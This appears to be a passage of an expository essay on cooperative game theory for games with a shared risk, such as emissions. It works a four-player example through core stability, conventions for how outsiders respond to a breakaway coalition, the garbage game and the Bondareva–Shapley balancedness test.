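# Stable agreements and the pricing of risk in games with a shared risk

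## The game: private gains and a shared risk

In a game with a shared risk, each player gains from its own activity, and every unit of that activity adds to a single stock of risk that all the players bear. Countries that burn coal are the standard example. Each keeps the electricity it makes, but the carbon dioxide warms the climate for all of them. When each player considers only its own interest, the players together run more risk than is good for them, and an agreement to cut back could leave them all better off. The agreement may still fail, because a country or group of countries may do even better by staying outside it. Economists have studied the problem mostly as cross-border pollution. Their tools come largely from cooperative game theory, which covers what groups of players can achieve by acting together and how they might divide the proceeds.

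### Payoffs

Player i chooses an amount of activity xᵢ. It gains bᵢ(xᵢ) from that activity and suffers harm dᵢ(R), where R = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ is the shared risk. Its payoff is

bᵢ(xᵢ) − dᵢ(R).

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) gives countries a payoff of exactly this form, with emissions as the activity and pollution damage as the harm. It also makes the usual assumptions that the gain is concave and the harm is convex. Each further unit of activity therefore adds less gain than the one before, while each further unit of risk does at least as much harm as the one before.

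The harm that one player's activity does to the others is an externality, an effect on other people that the person who causes it has no reason to take into account. A factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing imposes an externality because it does not pay for the extra laundry. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, call the externalities in this game "multilateral" because every player both causes and suffers them, "environmental" because the harm reaches everybody once it exists, and "additive" because the amount each player receives is the sum of what all players have emitted.

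Additivity is a strong condition because it requires a unit from one player to be exactly as bad as a unit from any other. This is approximately true of greenhouse gases. Flåm (2002), in *Balanced Environmental Games*, mentions acid rain as an important exception, since the pollution falls more heavily on some regions than on others.

R is a quantity here, not a probability, so it can equal 36. If the risk is the chance of a single catastrophe, it cannot exceed 1, and the assumption of convex harm needs a separate check.

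### Four players, acting singly and jointly

Suppose there are four identical players, and each receives a payoff of 10x − x²/2 − R in some unit of money, where x is the player's own activity and R is the shared risk. The first two terms are the player's gain from activity. The marginal gain is 10 − x, which falls from 10 when x = 0 to zero when x = 10. The last term is the harm from the shared risk. Each unit of risk costs every player 1, no matter who adds it.

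A player acting alone raises its activity, x, as long as the extra gain, 10 − x, exceeds the extra harm to itself, which is 1, so it stops at 9. When all four players choose 9, the shared risk is 36 and each player gets 90 − 40.5 − 36 = 13.5. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. For example, a player that dropped to 8 would lose 1.5 in gains and avoid only 1 in harm.

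Suppose the four players instead choose together to maximize their total payoff. Each extra unit of activity reduces the group's payoff by 4 through the shared risk, 1 for each player. The joint optimum is therefore where 10 − x = 4, with each player at 6. The shared risk falls to 24, and each player gets 60 − 18 − 24 = 18. The total payoff is 72, compared with 54 when they act separately, so cooperation gains the group 18, or 4.5 per player.

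For general gains and harms the two outcomes come from two conditions, where a prime marks the extra gain or harm from one more small unit:

- acting singly: bᵢ′(xᵢ) = dᵢ′(R) for every player i;
- acting jointly: bᵢ′(xᵢ) = d₁′(R) + d₂′(R) + … + dₙ′(R) for every player i.

Chander and Tulkens derive both conditions for their model of an economy. They prove that the Nash equilibrium is unique and that each player's emissions are the same in every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody doing worse. Players who want an efficient agreement therefore have only money to bargain over, because each player's emissions are already settled.

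The right-hand side of the joint condition is the shadow price of risk, which is the loss to all players together from one more unit of shared risk at the joint optimum. In the example it is 4. Each player bears 1 of that 4 and ignores the other 3 when it acts alone. Fan and Wang (2025), in *The w-value*, instead treat the price as a Lagrange multiplier, the amount by which a group's total gain would rise if it could emit one more unit. Both methods give the same figure at the joint optimum, where four players at 6 each would gain 10 − 6 = 4 per unit from a little more activity and lose 4 per unit from the added risk.

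Harm here rises in proportion to the total, which keeps the arithmetic short and makes a player's best choice 9 whatever the others do. If harm accelerates instead, a player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Grabisch and colleagues work an example with the same kind of gain but with harm that grows with the square of the total. If each of the four players here suffered R²/32 instead of R, each would choose 8 when acting singly and get 16, and the joint optimum would put each at 5 with a payoff of 25. The gap has the same cause as before. But if the other three went down to 5, the fourth's best reply would rise from 8 to about 8.5, which would offset part of their reduction.

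### Coalitions, side payments and the core

A coalition is any group of players that acts together, and the grand coalition is all of them. Members of a coalition take into account the harm they do to one another. In the original example, a coalition of two would count a harm of 2 for each unit of activity, and each member would choose 8 units, compared with 9 for a player acting alone and 6 for each player in the grand coalition.

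When the players are identical, the joint optimum automatically gives each an equal share of the total. Real players differ, so the joint optimum can leave some of them worse off than they would be with no agreement. Grabisch and colleagues consider countries that pollution hardly affects, and set their damage to zero. If the fourth player in the example also suffers no damage, then when all four act alone, it chooses 10 and gets 50, while the other three choose 9 and get 12.5 each. At the joint optimum, all four choose 7. The three vulnerable players then get 17.5 each, but the fourth gets only 45.5 and would refuse the agreement.

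A side payment, a transfer of money between members of an agreement, solves this. If each of the three pays the fourth 2, they keep 15.5 each and the fourth ends up with 51.5, so all four do better than they would without an agreement. Any total payment between 4.5 and 15, split equally among the three, would also work, so the members have to bargain over the amount.

A stable agreement must satisfy groups of players as well as individuals, because players can leave together. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff it can expect if it leaves the general agreement. The core is the set of divisions of the grand coalition's total that give every coalition at least its worth. For example, the four identical players could split their total of 72 as 12, 20, 20 and 20. If one departure would send everybody back to acting alone, the first player could get 13.5 by leaving, so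 this division is outside the core. An equal split of 18 each gives every player more than 13.5, but to be in the core it must also give every pair and every trio at least its worth.

Those tests need an assumption about how the other players respond, as well as the payoffs. With a shared risk, a pair that leaves and settles on 8 each still suffers from the choices of the other two, who might stay at 6 or go back to 9. Standard treatments of coalitions avoid this difficulty. The lecture notes on cooperative games from MIT OpenCourseWare, for example, cover only settings without externalities, where a player cares only about what its own coalition does.

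Whether the gain of 4.5 each is enough to keep the four players together therefore depends partly on what a group that leaves can expect from the remaining players.

### A short history

The question of whether an economy with externalities has a core goes back at least to *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969), which used a game in which players dump rubbish in one another's gardens and nobody can keep it out. Most of the work in the following years dealt with beneficial spillovers, as Shubik and Wooders observed in *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies* (1983). For harmful spillovers, Chander and Tulkens (1997) proposed that each player outside a coalition responds with its own best reply, and they used this to construct a division in the core. Helm then showed in *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game* (2001)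 that standard convexity assumptions are enough for such a division to exist. A year later, Flåm extended the result to several pollutants at once and used shadow prices to compute a core division for players who already hold emission rights. Researchers still use the same game. Fan and Wang build a market in emission permits on it, and Grabisch and colleagues use it to follow countries as they join and leave an agreement one at a time.

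### The order of work

Testing whether an agreement of this kind is stable takes five steps, which must be done in order because the later ones use the results of the earlier ones.

1. Set the worth of every coalition. This takes an assumption about what outsiders do after a coalition has left.
2. Test the core, by checking whether any division of the total gives every coalition at least its worth.
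3. Compute the shadow price of risk and the payments between members that would carry the agreement out.
4. Test for free riding, which means asking whether a single member would gain by leaving if the rest stayed together and readjusted. An agreement can pass the core test and fail this one, because the two tests may assume different reactions to a departure.
5. Check the convexity assumptions, since the general existence results depend on them.

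Companies that compete to build advanced AI can go through the same steps, though their case breaks several of the assumptions.

### What the core assumes

The core tests whether any group would do better outside an agreement, but it assumes that those inside keep to it. In the example, if three players keep to 6 and the fourth goes up to 9, the shared risk is 27. The fourth player then gets 22.5 and each of the others gets 15, so the joint optimum is not a Nash equilibrium. Chander and Tulkens prove the stronger result that the game has no strong Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no group could improve on while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Such a set would have to be both efficient and a Nash equilibrium, and no outcome in this game is both.

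The assumption is awkward for sovereign states. Grabisch and colleagues stress that no higher authority can impose an agreement on states, and they note that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. In an infinitely repeated game, the threat of punishment can enforce an agreement without a court, but they doubt that this would be easy to apply in international affairs.

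Money also has to change hands without loss and be worth the same to whoever pays it and whoever receives it. Fan and Wang ensure this by measuring every player's welfare in money. Flåm concedes that putting cooperation in purely monetary terms simplifies many of the conflicts involved. A moderate loss does not necessarily prevent a deal. In the case where the risk does not harm one player, the other three can afford to pay up to 15 and the fourth needs only 4.5, so a deal remains possible unless more than 70 percent of the money is lost in the transfer. No deal would be possible if the players flatly refused to pay or accept money.

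Finally, every player must know everyone's payoffs. Chander and Tulkens assume full information because they wanted to define the core soundly and prove that it is not empty before turning to anything more complicated. Flåm notes that his definition of a coalition's worth tacitly assumes that no player knows more than another. Hidden payoffs would matter as soon as side payments depend on them. Suppose that the fourth player suffers from the risk like everyone else but persuades the others that it does not. All four agree on 7 each, and the other three pay the fourth 6 in total to compensate it. Its true payoff is then 45.5 − 28 + 6 = 23.5, compared with 18 if it had told the truth, and the other three get 15.5 each.

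## Deciding what a breakaway group can expect

With a shared risk, a coalition's worth, v(S), is undefined until someone specifies what the outsiders would do. In the four-player example, the pair that leaves the agreement again settles on 8 units each, which gives each member a gain of 48 before any harm. If the outsiders stay at 6 each, as the agreement required, the shared risk is 28 and the pair gets 40 in total. If they go back to 9, the pair gets 28, and if they go up to 10, it gets 24. An equal split of the agreement's 72 gives the pair 36, so it would gain by leaving if the outsiders stay at 6 and lose in the other two cases.

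Economists handle this with a convention, a rule that fixes the outsiders' behaviour for every coalition that might leave. Most conventions are named after Greek letters. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so its worth is the same under all of them. If a convention makes outsiders less harmful, smaller coalitions are worth more while the total to be divided stays the same, so the core can shrink but cannot grow.

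### Outsiders who do their worst

Under the alpha convention, a coalition's worth is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. The coalition chooses its activities first, and the outsiders then choose whatever hurts it most. The beta convention reverses the order, so that the coalition sees what the outsiders have done and responds:

- alpha: v(S) = max over S's activities of the min over outsiders' activities of S's total payoff;
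- beta: v(S) = min over outsiders' activities of the max over S's activities of S's total payoff.

The order of choosing can matter a great deal. Suppose a coalition wins 1 if it picks the same side of a coin as the outsiders, and otherwise wins nothing. If it chooses first, it can be sure only of 0, but if it chooses second, it can be sure of 1. With a shared risk the order makes no difference, a result Chander and Tulkens credit to the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont. Whatever the coalition does, the outsiders hurt it most by running as much risk as possible, so it learns nothing by choosing second.

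Computing alpha worths for the running example requires a ceiling on the outsiders' activity. A natural ceiling is 10, since a player gains nothing from activity beyond that point. A player who leaves alone chooses 9 and faces 30 units from the other three, which gives it 49.5 − 39 = 10.5. A pair is worth 24 and a trio 43.5. The equal split of 18 each gives every possible breakaway group well above its alpha worth. The division 12, 20, 20, 20 also gives every such group more than its alpha worth, although it is outside the core if a departure sends everybody back to acting alone.

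The argument for alpha is that nobody can dispute the figure it gives. *A friendly computable characteristic function* (Reddy and Zaccour, 2014) traces the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who took a coalition's worth to be what it can guarantee its members. The convention also makes it easier for a core to exist. Herbert Scarf proved in 1971 that the alpha-core is non-empty whenever the players' options and preferences satisfy standard convexity and continuity conditions.

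But the outsiders would often have to hurt themselves to carry out the threat. In the example, if one player leaves and the three outsiders all go up to 10, they get 11 each. They would get 13.5 each by pursuing their own interests separately, and 15.5 each by continuing to cooperate. Chander and Tulkens ask why outsiders should behave this way, and why a coalition should expect them to. Stamatopoulos (2015), in *The Core of Aggregative Cooperative Games with Externalities*, calls the coalition's pessimism excessive or even unrealistic.

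Alpha worths also depend heavily on the ceiling. If the outsiders could choose up to 20, a lone player's worth would fall from 10.5 to −19.5, although no sensible player would choose 20. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler set no ceiling in his 1989 model of acid rain, so outsiders could inflict unlimited damage. No coalition could therefore gain by leaving, and every efficient outcome was in the core. Mäler concluded that the core was useless for this problem, but Chander and Tulkens blamed the alpha convention.

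Bergstrom and Rader (1978), in *An Economic Approach to Social Choice II*, show how weak the alpha test can be even with a ceiling on activity. In their example, two players each enjoy an activity that distresses the other, and they cannot make side payments. Player 1's payoff is y₁ − y₂²/2 and player 2's is y₂ − y₁²/2, where y₁ and y₂ are their activity levels. If each can choose any level up to 3, the most either can guarantee itself is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. If player 1 chooses 2 and player 2 chooses ½, player 1 gets 1.875 and player 2 gets −1.5. Player 2 would be better off if neither did anything, but the outcome is in the alpha-core because it is efficient and gives each player at least its guarantee.

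### The garbage game

A core can be empty even when every coalition expects the worst. Shapley and Shubik showed this with their garbage game, in which three neighbours each have one bag of rubbish that they can leave in anybody's garden. Each bag lowers the garden owner's payoff by 1. All three together must keep all three bags, so the grand coalition is worth −3. Two neighbours can dump both of their bags on the third, who can retaliate with only one, so the pair is worth −1. A neighbour acting alone gets two bags and is worth −2.

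If each neighbour keeps its own bag, any two of them have −2 between them and could have −1 by dumping their bags on the third. Suppose A and B do this to C and split the −1 equally, so that they have −0.5 each and C has −2. C can then offer B a better deal, in which they dump on A instead, leaving B with −0.25 and C with −0.75. A can break up that partnership in the same way, and this can continue without end.

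The same thing happens with any larger number of players. A coalition of all but one receives just the excluded player's bag, so it is worth −1. There are n such coalitions, and each player belongs to n − 1 of them. Adding up their demands gives

(n − 1) × (total payoff) ≥ −n.

The total payoff is −n, so the condition holds only if n − 1 is at most 1, and the core is empty with more than two players. (The test for a balanced game generalizes this way of adding up demands.) With two players, each ends up with the other's bag, and neither can do better.

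A less pessimistic assumption about outsiders cannot make the agreement stable, because coalitions already expect outsiders to dump everything on them. The instability comes from a majority's power over whoever it excludes. David Starrett objected to that power in *A Note on Externalities and the Core* (1973). As Bergstrom and Rader describe his proposal, members of a coalition may rearrange activities among themselves but may not impose any effects on people outside it. If every group in the garbage game must keep its own garbage, a pair is worth −2 and a single neighbour −1. The core then contains only the division in which everybody keeps one bag.

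Bergstrom and Rader also describe a looser rule, under which a coalition may do anything that leaves no outsider worse off. On a river where the only harm is pollution flowing downstream, a coalition could discharge anything as long as it included everyone living downstream of its members.

A group may also be able to protect itself without any rule. Nakayama (中山), in *Garbage Gameと排除費用について*, a Japanese paper on the garbage game and the cost of exclusion, uses Tokyo's "garbage war" as an example. Nearly all of the city's rubbish entered through Koto ward, which eventually revolted, and the governor proposed that each ward should deal with its own. Nakayama supposes that a coalition can pay to keep other people's rubbish out, but that the excluded players will then keep out the coalition's rubbish too. A coalition that leaves now faces an extra cost and cannot dump its rubbish on others, so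 the division in which each player deals with its own rubbish is back in the core, usually along with many other divisions.

In the garbage game, the neighbours choose where each bag goes, so Chander and Tulkens call its externalities "directional". A unit of shared risk, by contrast, harms everybody, including the player who creates it, so a trio that leaves the four-player agreement cannot shift the harm onto the fourth player. Shared risk therefore lacks the main cause of instability in the garbage game, but the remedies are also hard to use. Koto could stop the lorries at its border, whereas no country can keep out another's carbon dioxide. Starrett's rule, applied strictly, would forbid a departing pair from doing anything, since any activity would add to the outsiders' risk.

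### Outsiders who look after themselves

Chander and Tulkens wanted a convention under which outsiders neither punish a departing coalition nor ignore it. Under their gamma convention, the remaining players split up and each does what is best for itself, given what everyone else does. The coalition does what is best for its members jointly. Its worth is its payoff in the resulting Nash equilibrium, in which it counts as a single player.

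In the running example, the outsiders all choose 9. A lone player is worth 13.5, a pair 28 and a trio 46.5. The equal split is still in the core, though the core is smaller than under alpha. A player's share can range from 13.5 to 25.5, compared with 10.5 to 28.5 before.

Chander and Tulkens show that, in general, forming a coalition never lowers outsiders' emissions or raises total emissions compared with having no agreement. In the version of the example where harm accelerates, two players who form a coalition each cut back from 8 to about 6.4, and the other two each go up to about 8.2. The shared risk falls from 32 to 29.1, so the outsiders benefit without cutting back.

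This reaction can even leave two players worse off cooperating than acting separately. In Reddy and Zaccour's three-player example, if the harm from emissions accelerates steeply enough, the third player's extra emissions harm a cooperating pair more than coordination helps it.

The delta convention leaves this reaction out. The outsiders keep to the activities they would choose in the Nash equilibrium with no agreement, whatever the coalition does. Keeping to the agreed levels instead would leave them at 6 in the running example. Reddy and Zaccour recommend the delta convention mainly because it is much easier to compute. A well-known model of energy and emissions divides the world into 16 regions and has more than a million variables. Testing for a core in this model under the gamma convention would require solving for a separate equilibrium for each of 65,534 coalitions. Under delta, it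 would require solving for one equilibrium and then an ordinary maximization for each coalition.

They concede that the outsiders' failure to react is the main drawback. Chander and Tulkens had already objected to this kind of assumption, arguing that players have no reason to leave their choices unchanged when a coalition forms. Relative to the gamma figure, the error can only overstate a coalition's worth, since Reddy and Zaccour prove that its delta worth is never less than its gamma worth. They also prove that in games of this kind the delta-core is non-empty and lies inside the gamma-core, so any division that passes the delta test, which takes less computation, also passes the gamma test. When harm is proportional to the shared risk, as in the original example, the outsiders' best choice never changes and the two conventions give the same figures.

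Under gamma each outsider does what is best for itself, so the threat is more credible than under alpha. It is less convincing for the outsiders as a group. If one player leaves the four-player agreement, the other three can punish it by splitting up, but they then get 13.5 each instead of the 15.5 each they would get by staying together.

One answer is that the agreement's terms or the surrounding institutions might leave the others no choice. For example, an agreement could lapse as soon as anyone withdrew. Stamatopoulos notes that institutional arrangements sometimes allow only one coalition to form, so the players outside it have to act alone.

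### Outsiders who stay together

If the outsiders stay together, the core of the running example is empty. When one player leaves, the other three choose 7 each and the leaver chooses 9. The shared risk is 30, and the leaver gets 49.5 − 30 = 19.5. Any player could leave and get this much, so a stable division would have to give each of the four at least 19.5. That adds up to 78, but the grand coalition has only 72.

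The worths of coalitions of each size are as follows.

| Players in the coalition | Alpha and beta | Gamma and delta | Outsiders stay together | Equal share of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 54 |
| 4 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Whether the game has a stable agreement therefore depends on what players expect after a departure. Only a player leaving alone can make an agreement unstable. A pair facing another pair is worth 32, less than its 36, and a trio has only one outsider, who has nobody to combine with.

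When harm accelerates, the gamma and delta figures no longer match, but the verdicts stay the same. With harm of R²/32 and the same ceiling of 10, the worths are as follows, rounded to one decimal place.

| Players in the coalition | Alpha and beta | Gamma | Delta | Outsiders stay together | Equal share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 16 | 16 | 29.9 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 44.4 | 50 |
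| 3 | 54 | 61.2 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Chander and Tulkens note that a coalition is generally worth more if some of the outsiders group together, and that the core would then probably be smaller and might be empty. They therefore regard the gamma convention as assuming that the departing coalition is somewhat pessimistic. Other economists have assumed that the remaining members stay together when one leaves, an assumption also used in the test for internal stability.

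Deriving the outsiders' behaviour would be better than assuming it. Kóczy (2002), in *The Core in the Presence of Externalities*, proposes that the outsiders play a game like the original one among themselves and, if possible, reach an outcome in its core. The definition is recursive, because the core for four players depends on the core for the three who remain, which depends on the core for two.

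In the running example, this reasoning favours the leaver. Suppose one player has left and a second considers following. If the second left, the last two would stay together, since they get 28 as a pair and 27 apart, and the second leaver would get 15.5. The three remaining players get 46.5 together, so an equal split also gives each of them 15.5, which is just enough to keep them together. The first leaver can therefore expect its 19.5. On this view, no division among all four is stable, although the trio holds together only because of an exact tie.

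### How many separate groups to expect

The remaining players may also split up only partly, rather than separating completely or all staying together. If one player leaves and the other three divide into a pair and a single player, the one who leaves gets 15.5, less than the 18 it gets in the agreement. In this example, the agreement fails only if the other three all stay together.

Stamatopoulos derives a general condition for identical players. The condition applies to games in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and on the sum of everyone's actions, and falls as that sum rises, with some further conditions that the running example meets. If there are n players, a coalition of s has no reason to leave as long as it expects the outsiders to form at least

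n − s − (s − 1)

separate groups. A coalition with at least half of the players never has a reason to leave, however the outsiders arrange themselves. With ten players, a pair must expect at least seven groups among the eight outsiders, a trio five among seven, and a coalition of four three among six. A lone player must expect all nine others to act separately, which is the gamma convention again.

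If the outsiders split into enough groups, none of those groups can have more members than the departing coalition. Larger groups restrain themselves more, because each member takes into account the harm to more partners. In a game with a shared risk, everybody suffers the same harm, so the players who restrain themselves most get the lowest payoffs. Members of the departing coalition therefore get no more than the average across all players. The grand coalition achieves the highest possible total, so that average cannot exceed an equal share of that total.

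The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, it requires a player who leaves alone to expect three separate outsiders, although expecting two groups is enough to deter that player.

Fewer outside groups are enough to deter a breakaway in a narrower class of games, where a player's payoff is its own action multiplied by something that depends only on the total of all actions. An example is a market in which firms sell the same product and have the same constant cost per unit. In such a market, a coalition of any size behaves exactly like a single firm. If the outsiders form l groups, each of the l + 1 competitors gets an equal share of the profits, so a coalition of s firms does better by staying and taking its share s/n of the grand coalition's profit as long as l is at least n/s − 1. With ten firms, expecting four outside groups is enough to deter a pair, instead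 of seven. The running example is not in this class, because each player's gain from activity levels off.

Stamatopoulos says the biggest shortcoming of the analysis is its restriction to identical players. The argument depends on this restriction, because a large coalition of players who have little to gain from the activity might cut back sharply and lose very little.

A group thinking of leaving may not know how the others will react. Stamatopoulos (2021), in *On the core of economies with multilateral environmental externalities*, lets each coalition assign probabilities to the ways the outsiders might group themselves, and derives conditions for a non-empty core. The motivation was recent doubt about how the key players in climate negotiations would behave.

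In the running example, suppose a player thinks that if it leaves, the other three will stay together with probability p and otherwise all act singly. It can then expect 13.5 + 6p from leaving, which is no more than 18 as long as p is at most 0.75. Players who disagree about p can still reach a stable agreement if side payments reflect their beliefs. Together, the four demand 54 plus 6 times the sum of their probabilities, and they have 72 to divide, so the agreement can hold if their average p is at most 0.75. If one player is certain that the others would stay together, it must receive at least 19.5. The other three then get 17.5 each, which satisfies them if none puts the probability above two thirds. Each player therefore has a reason to overstate its confidence that the others would stay together.

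## Testing whether any division of the gains is stable

Once every coalition has a worth, checking whether a proposed division is stable is easy. With four players, only 14 coalitions might leave: four single players, six pairs and four trios. But if one division fails, another might still be stable, and there are infinitely many to try. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently found a condition on the worths alone that shows whether a stable division exists.

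### The Bondareva–Shapley test

Suppose players can divide their time among several coalitions. Coalition S operates for a fraction λ(S) of the time, with all its members present, and earns that fraction of its worth. The fractions are balancing weights if, for every player, the fractions for the coalitions that player belongs to add up to 1, so that each player's time is exactly used up.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty exactly when, for all balancing weights,

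sum over all coalitions S of λ(S) × v(S) ≤ v(N),

where N is the grand coalition. In words, no timetable of part-time coalitions earns more than the grand coalition earns by working full time. A game that meets this condition is a balanced game.

One half of the theorem has a short proof. If a division is in the core, each coalition S receives at least v(S). We can multiply each of these inequalities by λ(S) and add them up. Every player's share appears with a total weight of 1, so the weighted receipts add up to v(N), which must be at least the weighted sum of the worths. The garbage game fails this condition when each coalition of all but one player has a weight of 1/(n − 1). The other half follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, which implies that the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the most the players can earn under any balanced timetable.

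In the running example under the gamma convention, a single player is worth 13.5, a pair 28, a trio 46.5 and the grand coalition 72. Some balanced timetables earn the following amounts.

| Timetable | Total earned |
|---|---|
| Each player alone, full time | 54 |
| Two separate pairs, full time | 56 |
| All six pairs, a third of the time each | 56 |
| Player 1 with each of the others for a third of the time; the other three as a trio for two thirds | 59 |
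| A trio and a single player, full time | 60 |
| All four trios, a third of the time each | 62 |
| The grand coalition, full time | 72 |

Because the players are identical, one calculation covers every other timetable. The worth per member is 13.5 for a single player, 14 in a pair, 15.5 in a trio and 18 in the grand coalition. Any balanced timetable uses four units of players' time, and each unit yields at most 18, so no timetable can yield more than 72. With identical players, the core is non-empty exactly when it contains the equal split.

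When players differ, the test can also narrow the range of side payments. If the fourth player suffers no harm, the grand coalition is worth 98, the fourth player alone 50 and the three vulnerable players together 43.5. The balanced timetable that comes closest to 98 puts those three in one coalition and leaves the fourth alone. It earns 93.5, so the core is non-empty, but the fourth player must get at least 50 and at most 98 − 43.5 = 54.5. It earns 45.5 from its own activity at the joint optimum, so the others must pay it between 4.5 and 9 in total. The earlier limit of 15 assumed that the only alternative was no agreement, but the three can also limit risk among themselves, and they would be better off doing that than paying more than 9.

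### From a constructive proof to a general one

Calculating every worth shows whether a particular game has a core. An existence theorem shows it for a whole class of games in advance. The division that Chander and Tulkens constructed gave the first such theorem for the gamma convention. Besides concave gains and convex harm, their proof needs a limit on how fast harm can accelerate. As Reddy and Zaccour state the condition, for every coalition S of two or more players, and every member i,

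sum over the members j of S of dⱼ′(R at the joint optimum) ≥ dᵢ′(R with no agreement).

If harm accelerates as the shared risk rises, an extra unit does less harm at the joint optimum, where the risk is lower than it would be without an agreement. The condition limits this drop by requiring that one more unit at the optimum harm the members combined at least as much as one more unit without an agreement would harm any one of them.

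If harm is proportional to the shared risk, the condition always holds. It also holds in the version of the example where each player suffers R²/32. The shared risk is then 32 without an agreement and 20 at the optimum, so an extra unit of risk adds 2 to each player's harm without an agreement and 1.25 at the optimum. A pair's combined added harm at the optimum is 2.5, which exceeds 2. If each player instead suffers R²/8, the shared risk is 20 without an agreement and 8 at the optimum, and an extra unit adds 5 to each player's harm in the first case and 2 in the second. A pair's combined added harm at the optimum is then 4, which is less than 5, so the condition fails although harm is still convex.

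Helm removed this restriction. He showed that the game is balanced, using only standard convexity assumptions. According to Flåm, Helm's model has one good and one pollutant, payoffs that equal consumption minus harm, and production that pollution does not affect. The model therefore covers the R²/8 example. Helm's proof is more general, but it shows that a stable division exists without identifying one.

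Fan and Wang have since returned to the constructive approach. They state that a division based on a market in emission permits always lies in the gamma-core if gains are strictly concave and harm is strictly convex. They also assume that gains always rise with activity and that the first small unit is extremely valuable. The running example meets neither of the last two assumptions, because gains peak at 10 units of activity and the first unit is worth about 10.

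### How the balancing proof works

Flåm gives a proof that follows Helm's, and Reddy and Zaccour adapt the same argument to the delta convention. The idea is to turn any balanced timetable into a plan the grand coalition could carry out, and show that this plan earns at least as much as the timetable.

The argument works for any balancing weights, but the steps below use the timetable in which player 1 pairs with each of the other three players for a third of the time, and those three form a trio for their remaining two thirds. This timetable earns 59 in the running example. Let xᵢ(S) be the activity that player i would choose as a member of S if S left, and let R(S) be the resulting total risk, including the outsiders' activity.

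1. **Average the activities.** Each player chooses the weighted average of its activities in the coalitions it belongs to. Player 1 would always choose 8, so its average is 8. The others would choose 8 in a pair and 7 in the trio, so they average 7⅓. This step uses convexity of the feasible choices, because a player who can choose 7 or 8 must also be able to choose any level in between. The grand coalition can then carry out the whole plan.
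2. **Compare the gains.** Because gains are concave, the gain from an average activity is at least the average of the gains. An activity of 7⅓ brings a gain of 46.44, compared with an average of 46.33 from spending a third of the time at 8 and two thirds at 7.
3. **Compare the risks.** The plan's shared risk is no greater than the average of R(S) over the coalitions that any given player belongs to. Here the plan creates a risk of 30. Player 1 would face 34 in each of its pairs, and each of the others would face 31⅓ on average.
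4. **Compare the harms.** Harm increases with risk, so the lower risk does no more harm to anyone. Because harm is convex, the harm from an average risk is no greater than the average of the harms.
5. **Add everything up.** The plan gives each player at least its average payoff under the timetable. Adding these averages over all players gives the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths. The joint optimum is at least as good as this plan, so v(N) is at least that sum. In the example, the plan earns 67.33, which lies between the timetable's 59 and the optimum's 72.

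Step 3 depends on how outsiders behave. For any player i, the activity of the coalitions that include i counts equally on both sides of the comparison. It remains to show that the coalitions without i create no more risk, weighted by time, than the outsiders that the coalitions with i face.

If everyone kept to the activities they would choose with no agreement, the two amounts would be equal, because each other player j spends as much time in coalitions without i as i spends in coalitions without j. Both times equal 1 minus the time they spend together. But under the gamma convention, the members of a coalition run no more risk in total than they would with no agreement, and outsiders run no less, so the inequality holds.

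This comparison also requires convexity. Suppose that forming a coalition raised the total risk. Because harm is convex, an extra unit would then hurt each player at least as much as before. With concave gains, no outsider would have a reason to do more, and coalition members would have even less reason, since they also count the harm to their partners. The total therefore could not have risen. This means an extra unit hurts each outsider no more than before. Outsiders then have no reason to cut back, so any reduction must come from the coalition.

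Flåm assumes that each coalition can foresee how much the outsiders will emit, instead of deriving the outsiders' behaviour from an equilibrium. He also assumes that the comparison in step 3 holds. He therefore does not have to show that every coalition's game has exactly one equilibrium. His theorem also covers more general payoffs and pollution that reduces production, as long as payoffs and technology satisfy the same kind of convexity.

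His approach also explains why the core of the running example is empty when outsiders stay together. Take the timetable in which all four players act alone. Each expects the other three to cooperate and choose 7 each, for a total of 21. But each of those three chooses 9 when acting alone, for a total of 27. Step 3 fails because it requires 27 to be no more than 21. The averaged plan has everyone at 9 and a shared risk of 36, while each player expected only 30. Gains and harms are just as convex as before, but the proof fails because each player counts on restraint from others who would show none if they left.

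### More general payoffs

The payoffs so far have subtracted harm from a separate gain. Stamatopoulos (2018), in *On the γ-core of asymmetric aggregative games*, extends Helm's method to aggregative games, the class his earlier result covered, in which payoffs depend on a player's own action and the total. The players can now differ. Each player chooses from a closed interval, and the theorem rests on three assumptions:

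- payoffs are smooth, and equilibrium actions satisfy the usual first-order conditions;
- the marginal payoff from a player's own action, including its effect through the total, strictly decreases both in that action and in the total;
- every player's payoff falls as the total rises, or every player's payoff rises with it.

The rising case covers contributions to a public good. Under either version of the third assumption, the paper concludes that the gamma-core is non-empty.

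The running example narrowly fails the second of Stamatopoulos's three assumptions because a player's marginal payoff, 10 − x − 1, does not depend on the total. Helm's theorem still covers the example, and both versions with accelerating harm satisfy all three assumptions.

A more serious difficulty arises when gains and harms are not separate. The proof requires a player's payoff from an average action and an average total to be at least the average of its payoffs. The paper infers this from the second assumption, but the inference can fail. Suppose a firm's profit is its output times 10 minus the industry's total output, a simple version of the Cournot market that the paper gives as a typical case. This example satisfies the second assumption, since marginal profit is 10 minus the firm's output minus the total. The firm earns 5 if it produces 1 out of a total of 5, and 21 if it produces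 3 and is the only producer. The average is 13, but producing 2 out of a total of 4 earns only 12. The 2018 working paper's proof therefore does not cover such a market, though the market's core may still be nonempty. With separate gains and harms, the inference is sound because the second assumption makes gains strictly concave and harm strictly convex.

### Convex games and balanced games

A convex game meets a stronger condition than a balanced one. For any two coalitions S and T,

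v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T),

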